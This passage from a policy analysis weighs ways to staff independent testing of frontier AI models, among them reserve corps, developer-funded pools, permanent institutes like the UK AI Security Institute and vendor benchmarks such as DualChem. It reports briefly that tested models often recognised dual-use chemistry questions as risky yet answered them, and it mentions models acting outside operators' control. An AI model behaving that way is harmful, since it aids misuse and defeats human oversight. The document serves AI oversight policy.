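The US Tech Force is the best recent test of federal recruitment, although its members are full-time employees, not reservists. OPM launched it in December 2025, aiming to place 1,000 people in the first cohort. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. By May, OPM had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work. That number rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*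 (2026).

The figure of ten, which Washington Technology was still reporting at the start of June, is out of date. OPM has since placed several hundred people in about five months. Even so, after 11 months the programme was only halfway to its goal. In May, about 190 people had been through selection and were waiting to start, so a lack of interest did not cause the delay. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June that onboarding takes too long. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal cloud-security programme, blamed hiring rules that favour veterans.

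A slow start could be acceptable, because the reserve's members would stay in their own jobs and the government would lose nothing until it needed them. But a reserve that Congress approved today would probably not be ready for most of a year, and the president's version has no announced date.

The Tech Force also recruits the wrong people for specialist evaluation, because it is for technologists early in their careers. The Pentagon's related "War Force" takes young recruits for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*), and OPM wants at least a third of all outside hires across government to be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). These goals are sensible for an ageing workforce, but they will not produce someone who has spent 15 years growing viruses and can tell whether a model's advice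 would work.

### Engineers for emergencies

The main objection to using these reserves for independent evaluation is that they would recruit AI engineers for emergencies, many of them from the companies whose models need testing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they address only crisis response, and they leave the staffing of preventive work, which includes most evaluation, to further research.

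The proposal lists eight categories of talent to recruit. One is model evaluation and red teaming, and the others include hardware, data forensics and defence against adversarial attacks. None is biology, chemistry or medicine, even though the proposal's scenarios include AI-assisted biological weapons. It calls for agencies to record which of their own staff combine AI with biosecurity. It also suggests holding the training exercises alongside major AI conferences because many reservists would already be there, though few virologists would be.

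The reserve deliberately includes developers' staff. This is a good choice in an emergency, because if a model is stolen or begins to act outside its operators' control, the people who built it will understand it best. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company whose model had caused a crisis could benefit from joining the response, for example by limiting the damage to its reputation. They argue that crisis work leaves less room for undue influence than policymaking does, because it is brief and mostly technical.

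This answer does not apply to evaluation. Grading a model's answers is also technical work, but it produces a verdict on a company's product, and the same company will return with another model within months. An engineer from a rival developer would also have an interest in the verdict, and would see a competitor's unreleased model. Criminal law already bars SGEs from matters that directly affect their employer's finances, unless they obtain a waiver. A corps that admitted developers' staff would therefore have to exclude them from many of the tests they were best qualified to run.

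A reserve could also take people from existing independent evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues name METR as a possible source of evaluation experts. Calling up METR's researchers for a month would help the government's testing but set back METR's by about as much. Recruiting university chemists who have never tested a model would add to the total supply of evaluators.

### What routine evaluation would need

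The structure of the National AI Reserve Corps could serve routine evaluation if Congress or OPM changed whom the corps recruits and when it calls them up. O'Brien and colleagues already allow for calling up members at another agency's request as well as in a crisis. An evaluation corps could work mainly through such requests, so that NIST could, for example, book two virologists for the month when it expects a new model.

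The host would have to base recruitment on the tests, listing the fields in which it needs expert judgment, such as virology, toxicology and radiation physics, and looking for people with recent practical experience in each. Knowledge of AI would be useful but not essential, since NIST's own testers could operate the model. Current employees of AI developers could stay on a separate list for emergencies. Recruiting this way would avoid the EU panel's shortage of domain experts.

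The limit of 130 days a year would rarely matter. In Amazon's trial, each expert graded about 40 attack plans, which would take ten working days even at two hours per plan. Universities should find it easier to release one person for two weeks than to lose several at once in a crisis, although a 30-day window before a model's release would still give them little notice.

The reserve would keep the joint exercises but use them to practise grading. Reservists could all grade the same sample of answers, compare their scores and discuss their disagreements. The split among Anthropic's three chemists shows why this would be worthwhile. A panel that had practised together might still disagree, but the evaluator would have a better idea of whether the chemists saw different things in the model or were using the scale differently.

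Even after these changes, the corps would serve only federal agencies. SGEs work for the government, so SecureBio or a university laboratory could not call on them for its own studies. The programme office could, however, keep a second list of members willing to work for approved outside evaluators on their own time, under ordinary contracts. If members agreed, the office could share its checks on their qualifications and outside interests with those evaluators. It would have to decide which evaluators to approve and who would pay.

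## A pool paid for by developers but assigned by someone else

A reserve corps would run on public money, while two other proposals would have developers pay for testing without choosing the tester. The case for this is strong because developers have far more money than any public evaluator, profit from the models, and already pay for some outside testing. But if a developer also chose its evaluator, an evaluator hoping for another contract would have a reason to go easy on it. If a separate body collects the money and assigns the evaluators, testing can grow along with the industry, and no evaluator has to please a particular company.

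Industry has paid for shared inspectors before. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV organisations that now check cars and medical devices. The parallel is imperfect because a faulty boiler threatened the brewer's own premises, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people unconnected to its developer.

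### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers assets such as chips and data centres. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. Philanthropists could also contribute.

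An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Keeping the companies at a distance would also ease the concerns about competition law that can arise when rivals pool resources. The fund would set criteria for assessors, including a record in red teaming and good security of their own, and approve a range of evaluation methods. It would then select and pay the assessors itself. An assessor working with a single developer would have to move on after a set period, under a rule modelled on the one for auditors of listed companies in Britain. Koivula and Tlaie also call for a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and for sanctions against companies that retaliate.

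The levy is $500 per million dollars of spending. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, so a single company would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million. They note that this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Four contributors would together pay between $38 million and $200 million a year.

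Because the charge is a percentage, the fund grows as developers build more. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million if all of it counted. A company that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million, or $25 million if only half of the budget went on general-purpose AI. A company that also builds warehouses or ordinary cloud services would therefore have a reason to count as little of its spending as possible as AI, so the fund would need a common accounting rule and someone to check the figures.

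Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy on developers that rent their computing power. Rent is mostly an operating cost, so a company could train a frontier model in someone else's data centre and owe very little. A levy on the total cost of computing power, whether owned or rented, would treat developers more evenly.

### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee their work. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign the auditor.

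The Federation, a science policy organisation, compares this with crash tests for cars, safety checks on toys, and the approval of aircraft and drugs. It also cites the auditing of public companies by accountants whom an independent board oversees. Public companies still hire their own auditors, so the audit comparison supports accreditation better than it supports neutral assignment, and the clearinghouse would be stricter than the system it is modelled on.

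The Federation argues that two Supreme Court decisions have made it less attractive to have a federal agency do all the testing. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The Federation expects agencies to lose independence and expertise as a result, so it would have private firms do the technical work under federal supervision. However, the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so political pressure could still affect whom it accredits and assigns.

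The American and British government institutes test models, so the Federation overstates the problem when it writes that safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. But the institutes test under voluntary agreements, and a developer that wants a private evaluation can still choose the firm.

### What happened to the AI Safety Fund

Developers have already tried a common fund on a small scale. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined four philanthropic donors to create the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million in initial commitments. The philanthropic donors were the Packard and McGovern foundations, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, its largest grant that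 year, according to AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, ran the fund with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. In the first round, in 2024, the fund supported researchers it had approached itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

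The later rounds were open to applicants. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. Reviewers would judge proposals on eight criteria, including likely impact, feasibility, the applicants' technical qualifications and plans for peer review. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and the fund promised that criticizing its donors would not disqualify them.

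The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that the fund had received more than 100 proposals and awarded over $5 million to 11 of them, an average of a little over $450,000 each. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon on its attack-planning trial, received one for a benchmark and an uplift study. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and several universities also received grants.

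By then the fund had lost its independent manager. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was closing, citing a financial crisis and a poor funding climate for American nonprofits. The Frontier Model Forum took over. It has paid out two rounds of grants and is keeping the rest of the money for narrowly scoped research projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

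The fund shows that developers will contribute to a shared fund and that good evaluators will apply for the money. It did not test neutral assignment, because grantees proposed their own research. It also supported work only on models already released, and never sent an evaluator it had chosen into a company before a launch. The sums were small too. At the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's range, a single developer would pay almost as much in one year as the AI Safety Fund announced at its launch from all its donors.

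### Taxes, donations and levies

Tax funding gives developers the least influence over an evaluator, but the amount depends on the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US government's testing unit at NIST has $10 million, a fifth of what one developer would pay at the top of the proposed levy range. Legislators can cut a public budget, and the government can redirect the work, as it did with the US unit in 2025.

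Philanthropy can move faster and is growing. The grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But evaluation has to compete with other causes for this money, and a donor can change its mind without consulting anyone. Individual funds also close. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all, according to EA Funds, which has launched a successor with a new team.

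Donations can also raise suspicions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may therefore still struggle to convince a sceptical government that it is neutral.

A levy could raise more than most of these sources and would grow without a new appropriation or appeal. But the companies being evaluated can stop paying unless a law requires them to contribute. Even a compulsory levy would shrink if developers cut their investment, perhaps while also cutting their own safety teams.

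Drawing money from several sources limits the damage when one of them withdraws. The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. According to UK AISI, it has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If OpenAI left, about four-fifths of the money would remain, although Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition. The project pays for AI safety research, which is less awkward for a donor than an unfavourable report on its next product. A pool of experts would do best to spend tax money on the small permanent staff who check and assign the experts, and developers' money on the testing itself. If a company then withdrew, the pool might run fewer tests but would not have to close.

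### Does payment bias an evaluator?

Evidence from other industries suggests that evaluators are often less rigorous when they have a financial interest in pleasing the client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research in which financial auditors tended to do poorer work when clients showed interest in buying other services from them. It reports similar patterns in credit ratings and supply-chain audits. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

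The best evidence for a common fund comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, which *Outsider Oversight* also describes. Auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. A firm that stops paying its auditor usually loses control over the choice of auditor too, so the trial is better evidence for making both changes together than for changing only how auditors are paid.

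Nobody has run a comparable trial with AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. But they consider the evidence on alternatives too limited to recommend a payment model, and call for more research. Their caution is reasonable about the details of a fund, but it is a weaker reason to let developers keep choosing their evaluators, since the existing arrangement is no better supported by evidence.

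Evaluators have asked for less than a common fund. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its independence condition rules out ownership by a developer, payment that depends on the findings, and other significant business with a developer, but not an ordinary fee. The condition would prevent the worst conflicts, including Andersen's, but an evaluator with one or two large clients would still have to worry about losing them.

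### What a common fund leaves in place

Even when a fund pays and selects the evaluators, the developer still controls access to the model. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need a good relationship with a company to see its future models, and may avoid findings that might damage that relationship. Paying an evaluator well achieves little if the developer allows only a few days with a restricted version of the model. The contribution agreement would have to set the length and depth of access in advance, for whichever evaluator the fund chose.

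Neutral assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If only two organisations can run a particular test, and one of them has just worked for the developer, the fund has hardly any choice of evaluator.

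Database software offers a small precedent for handling this problem. *The LDBC Financial Benchmark* (2023) says that the task force responsible for a benchmark normally appoints an impartial auditor to check a company's result, but may appoint itself if it cannot find a suitable outsider. An AI fund could make a similar exception, but it would do better to increase the supply of outside experts first, as the Federation proposes to do with part of its fee.

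Rotation also has a drawback, because an evaluator new to a developer may spend much of a short testing window learning its systems. *Outsider Oversight* notes that auditors learn more about a firm the longer they stay, even though long service can weaken their independence. The fund could reduce the time lost by overlapping the outgoing and incoming teams, but it would have to pay both during the overlap.

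Even with these measures, evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole for their income. Under a percentage levy, the fund would shrink if their findings persuaded developers to build less. This would probably have little effect on any single report, since one evaluator's verdict would rarely change the size of the fund. It could matter more if evaluators had to decide whether a practice common to every developer was unsafe.

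### Donors on the board

The AI Safety Fund gives some reason to worry that donors will regain influence through a fund's management. Experts from AI companies sat on its advisory committee from the start, and the Forum, the developers' own industry body, took control when Meridian closed. The fund presented the change as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". That connection may help researchers find useful topics, but it would disqualify a body that assigns evaluators to those same developers.

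There is no evidence that a donor blocked a grant or softened a result, and the promise to consider critics was a sensible safeguard. The more important weakness was that an independent manager's financial trouble was enough to hand the fund to the industry. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's role as a precedent for independent administration, but they wrote more than two months after Meridian announced its closure. A new fund would need several years of operating costs in reserve, and a rule that sends its assets to another independent body if its manager fails.

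Former industry staff could help run the fund, and their knowledge would be useful, as long as nobody with a current stake in a developer voted on accreditation or assignments. Developers could still comment publicly on technical standards. The clearinghouse has an advantage here, since a federal body could not be transferred to a trade association simply because its manager ran out of money.

### Why a developer would stay

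The least secure premise is that developers will be willing to take part. They have shown more interest in outside scrutiny this year. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum, in its letter, welcomes calls by frontier companies to bring evaluators inside. But *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. A company may also be willing to admit evaluators it knows but refuse to let someone else choose its evaluators.

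An opt-in scheme therefore has to offer something in return. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a related model in which licensed private organisations check AI systems against government standards. Developers would take part to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. A private fund could offer the signal, but only government can change a company's legal position, so the clearinghouse has more to bargain with. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will provide another incentive by lowering premiums for companies that undergo credible evaluations, though they acknowledge that the scale of AI risks makes this difficult.

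The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives some idea of how well such rewards work. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements. Brundage and colleagues report that many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The code requires independent external evaluations if signatories can find qualified assessors. A pool with enough qualified assessors would make it much harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find any.

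A developer that expected a bad result would have the most reason to leave the fund, and is also the one that most needs testing. Sanctions would not help much, because the strongest penalty a voluntary fund can impose is expulsion, which releases the company from both the levy and the evaluator. Multi-year contracts would make a sudden exit harder. A compulsory levy would do more to keep developers in, but it would need legislation, and a legislature willing to impose the levy could also require the evaluations.

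### A list of people as well as organisations

Both proposals would fund organisations that then find their own virologists and chemists, so the experts would not be neutrally assigned. An evaluator that picks its own graders can end up with a lenient panel, by accident or by design, and the split among Anthropic's three chemists shows how much the choice can matter. The body that assigns the evaluator should therefore help choose the graders.

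The AI Assessment Fund could do this by extending its eligibility criteria to individuals. Its staff would check specialists' qualifications, keep their declarations of interests up to date and record their availability. For a biology test, the fund would appoint an organisation to run the work and draw graders at random from the virologists on its list, excluding anyone with a tie to the developer or a close competitor. It would pay the graders directly, so that their next job did not depend on pleasing the organisation either.

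The clearinghouse could also accredit individuals. Brundage and colleagues already suggest specialty endorsements for auditors, and subcontracting or consortia for organisations that lack some expertise they need. A toxicologist or radiation physicist could hold an endorsement personally and keep it when changing employers. Small auditing firms would benefit most, since they could compete for work without employing a specialist in every field.

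A 2025 California bill offers a rough model for the paperwork. According to the California State Assembly, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and pay a fee no higher than the cost of running the scheme. The agency would publish the information auditors supplied, accept reports of misconduct, and keep those reports until ten years after the auditor left the register.

A pool of domain experts could copy the misconduct reports but should change the rest. A professor who grades answers for a week each year has little reason to pay to enrol, so the levy should cover that cost. Specialists in weapons-related fields may want their names kept off a public website. The fund could publish the number of experts in each field and the rules for choosing them, and let an outside auditor inspect the full list.

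## The case for permanent staff or bought expertise instead of a pool

Besides subject experts, an evaluation needs people who can get the model running, find ways round its safeguards, keep the questions secret and work out whether a surprising score comes from the model or from a faulty test. The case against a pool is that these are the people evaluators most lack, and that a professor who comes in for two weeks a year cannot do their work. Few supporters of permanent institutions or outside contractors explicitly argue against a pool, but they would spend the money elsewhere.

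### Britain's permanent team

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023, is the best working example. UK AISI says its technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit labs and have priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes its testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the current rate, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

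A team that stays together can build tools and keep improving them. The institute wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Staff who test one model after another also know which prompts drew out the last model's best work and on which tests it scored close to the maximum. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and call its technical staff its "most critical asset".

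The institute wanted some of the most sought-after people in their fields, and in 2024 it took the problem of hiring them to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment (*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has attracted top technical talent even though it pays less than the private sector. This is good evidence that a government can employ AI evaluators permanently, which advocates of a reserve tend to doubt.

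The institute still uses outsiders. Its advisory board includes national security specialists and Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's panel. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute also help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service could then certify. The government would get a "predictable roster of potential suppliers", a pool of firms developed through a permanent institution rather than in place of one.

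Another possible source of specialists is the AI Biosecurity Lab, on which the British government plans to spend £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so its scientists might be good graders for the institute's biology tests. However, OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute would have to consider that tie before asking the lab's staff to judge either company's next release.

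Permanent staff do not secure access to models either. Britain's institute has no legal power to demand it, and in September 2026 it lost access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to withhold new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. A pool could not have prevented this, but the episode weakens the claim that a skilled team and good relations with developers are enough to secure access.

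### Two plans for the United States

The Federation of American Scientists, which also published the clearinghouse proposal, has published plans for two permanent American institutions. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the government's existing testing unit, CAISSI, into "CAISI+", named after the unit's earlier name. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes creating a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

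| Institution | Staff | Yearly budget | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | Already running |
| CAISI+ | 80 to 150 technical staff | $67–155 million, after $155–275 million in set-up costs | 18 months or more |
| National AI Laboratory, small version | Dozens of researchers and support staff | A few tens of millions of dollars | About 18 months |
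| National AI Laboratory, full version | Comparable to an existing centre with about 700 staff | Comparable to that centre's $130 million | About 18 months |

Much of the set-up cost of CAISI+ would go on a secure computing facility. Some evaluations require a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and an evaluator that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo therefore calls for a facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by other states. It cites one estimate that the facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. A pool of part-time experts could not provide such a facility, and a visiting chemist would need one to work on the most sensitive tests.

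CAISI+ would also need exceptions from normal federal hiring rules. The laboratory's main attraction is that it would avoid those rules altogether. It could recruit from the same people as industry and let them publish their research and work on problems that a company might not allow. According to the memo, many senior industry researchers have been seeking university posts despite much lower salaries, so the laboratory could appeal to more people than a comparison of pay would suggest.

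But the laboratory could not replace CAISSI. Before creating an FFRDC, a department must show that existing sources do not meet its needs and that it has the expertise to judge the centre's work, so the Commerce Department would have to keep some capable evaluators of its own. The memo suggests that CAISSI and the laboratory exchange staff often. It also says that the Energy Department drew complaints of micromanagement after it tightened oversight of its own centres. An expert panel quoted in the memo advised sponsors to decide what research they want and leave the methods to the laboratory.

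O'Brien and colleagues' objection to the cost of permanent specialists applies more to the full laboratory than to CAISI+, which would have at most 150 technical staff. Delay is a bigger problem for both. The Commerce Department's existing FFRDC, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from first notice to final contract. The CAISI+ memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, but CAISI's budget has not grown since mid-2025, so the government will miss that date by a long way.

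Even at full size, CAISI+ would employ few people in any one science. The memo assigns 25% to 35% of CAISI+ staff, or about 38 to 53 people in an organisation of 150, to red teaming, assessing misuse and weapons risks, and managing security. They would have to cover cyberattacks as well as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which might leave room for only a few biologists and perhaps one toxicologist.

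### Hiring organisations that already have teams

A government that wants to move faster could turn to established organisations. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the general idea but want institutions with a record of serving the public to do the testing.

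One proposal would pair an organisation such as the research institute RAND with a nonprofit such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. RAND has decades of experience with national security and classified research, while the Center has expertise in civil and political rights. Together they could coordinate existing evaluators in governments, universities and nonprofits. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, but none of its money would go towards deciding what counts as safe. Developers would also sign multiyear agreements tying their funding to access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

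Pairing RAND with a civil-rights group has clear advantages over a new list of individuals. RAND already has offices, managers and procedures for secret work, and it can assign a team to a problem for months. The civil-rights group makes it less likely that evaluators will test only for the dangers that worry security agencies. But neither organisation's main strength is virology or toxicology, so they would still have to find those specialists. If they coordinated evaluators across the country, they would soon need to track availability, qualifications and conflicts of interest, and so would be running something very like a pool.

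Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) makes the case for buying expertise from companies. Scale, which sells training data and evaluations, wants the government to choose which risks to test for and interpret the results, while outside evaluators build and run the tests. It argues that this could start immediately, without a new law or agency. It also wants evaluators to prepare tests before an emergency, which is one of the main arguments for a pool.

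### DualChem

Scale has tried this arrangement with CAISSI. The two signed a joint research agreement in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale published the resulting benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026.

DualChem has 600 "dual-use" questions about laboratory chemistry, including molecular design, synthesis and purification. A student might ask one of them for a legitimate experiment, and someone else might ask it to cause harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and that evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed each one. Specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in the US government helped define the scope and categories.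 The announcement gives the chemists' qualifications but not their names or employers, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of them also works for a developer.

Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one. That is a substantial gain, but these people already knew some chemistry, so the result is weak evidence of how well a complete novice would do.

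The findings on safeguards are more worrying, because models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. When Scale asked models to rate how serious each scenario was, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'.

DualChem shows that a vendor can assemble chemists and produce a useful test without a public pool. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily do the same in any field the government cares about. The first test took 20 months from the signing of the agreement. Later ones should go faster because the partners now know each other, but a government that needed a new test within weeks could not rely on getting it this way.

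Scale's ties to AI developers make it harder to treat the company as independent. It has worked with leading developers since 2023, and Meta bought a large minority stake in it in June 2025. Scale would probably fail the AI Evaluator Forum's independence condition on both counts, though the Forum wrote that condition for evaluators working inside AI companies.

There is no evidence that Scale favoured a customer. The government chose the subject, and the overall results were unflattering for the industry. But Scale chose the chemists and ran the tests, and an average across 30 models would not reveal favouritism towards one company, which would show up in the ranking. Scale also has to keep the questions secret, since Fenkell stresses that the models must never have seen them. Because Scale sells training data to developers, it needs a strict barrier between that business and its testing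 business.

CAISSI could reduce these risks while still using the vendor. It could keep some of the questions to itself and test the models on them separately. It could also ask a few chemists with no connection to Scale to check a sample of the answers and severity ratings. CAISSI could draw these chemists from a small pool, and the work would take each of them perhaps a few days.

### Evaluators inside the developers

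Some of the newest proposals would put evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included this idea in the legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

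An evaluator on a developer's premises can follow a model during training and see how staff use it before its release. This matters more as developers use unreleased models for their own research. The job requires someone who is there most of the time, understands the company's systems and knows whom to ask when a record is missing. A visitor who came for three days each quarter would spend much of that time catching up.

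Demand for full-time staff could grow quickly. Placing four evaluators at each of the five developers that have testing agreements with the US government would create 20 posts, not counting managers or any extra staff needed to rotate evaluators so they don't grow too close to the developers. A reserve would be a poor way to fill these posts, because the 130-day limit on special government employees means each post would need roughly two people, with a handover between them.

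A pool could supply some of these evaluators through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend people to agencies for long enough. The pool's records would help an agency find candidates, but anyone who took such a post would no longer be available for occasional work. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to make evaluation a profession is a better long-term answer. It includes scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that discourage people from using the work as a stepping stone to a job at a developer.

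Embedded evaluators would still need to consult specialists. Someone good at following training runs may not know whether a model's new synthesis route would work. A toxicologist who has already passed the necessary checks could look at it the same week.

### If models already beat the experts

A more radical objection is that evaluators will soon need few human experts of any kind. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. If a model outperforms the virologists who grade its answers, their grades may be of little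 use.

This point is serious for tests with known answers, which software can often mark. It is weaker elsewhere, because finding a mistake can be easier than producing a good plan. For example, Anthropic's reviewers caught errors by Claude Mythos 5.1 even though the model had far outscored the experts on a virology test.

Uplift studies also need human participants. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that an evaluation has to establish what a model adds to the tools someone already has, for instance whether it reduces the expertise they need. A model's own score does not measure that. The UK institute concluded in December 2025 that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no reliable benefit.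 Settling a disagreement like this takes more laboratory trials with human participants, and specialists to design and judge them.

AI graders have problems too. DualChem's severity ratings suggest that models are still bad at judging which chemistry questions are dangerous, although experts can also disagree. Most of the capable graders are developers' products, so an evaluator that relied on them would again depend on the developers it was trying to be independent of. Models also learn from widely circulated tests, so evaluators keep needing questions that no model has seen. A model can draft these, but someone has to check that the questions are sound and the official answers are right.

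Evaluators will probably need less routine grading and more work from a small number of very good specialists. That weakens the case both for a pool of several hundred graders and for employing many scientists permanently.

### Specialists for a few days a year

Amazon's trial of attack plans shows the limits of permanent staff. At two hours per grading, the marking alone would take about 700 working days, or roughly three people working full-time for a year. An institute could easily afford three more employees, but three people could not cover biology, chemistry, radiation, nuclear physics and the methods of terrorists and criminals, or give each plan four independent scores. Amazon needed far more people, each for only a short time.

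A permanent institute should therefore employ the people it needs every month, including AI engineers, experts in test design and at least one scientist in each main field of risk. A pool can supply specialists the institute needs only occasionally, such as a plant pathologist, a radiochemist or a second toxicologist to break a tie. Staff scientists would know enough to brief these specialists and notice careless grading, and the institute would provide the software and secure computers.

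If Congress will pay for only one of the two, it should pay for permanent staff rather than a pool. CAISI could manage without a pool by recruiting specialists for each project, although this would be slow and would repeat some work. A list of excellent chemists, however, would be of little use to an agency with nobody to run the model.

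## Who counts as free of developer ties

Even an institute with its own engineers must decide which outside chemists and toxicologists to trust to judge a developer's model. The EU's panel excludes people who currently work for a developer, while the National AI Reserve Corps would deliberately recruit them. The two developer-funded schemes deal mainly with who chooses the testing organisation, and less with the individuals it hires.

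Whether an expert counts as free of developer ties depends largely on the task. A toxicologist who once spent a week working for a developer can safely help design a general chemistry test, but it is less clear that she should grade that developer's next model.

### What a rule can do about each kind of tie

A pool can refuse to admit an expert who has a tie to a developer, require her to disclose the tie, or admit her but keep her off the tasks it affects (recusal).

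Current employment at a developer is the easiest tie to ban. It is simple to check, and an employee has an obvious interest in how the developer's models or a competitor's are judged. Paid contracts create a similar but smaller interest, and banning them also works because an expert can finish a contract before joining the pool.

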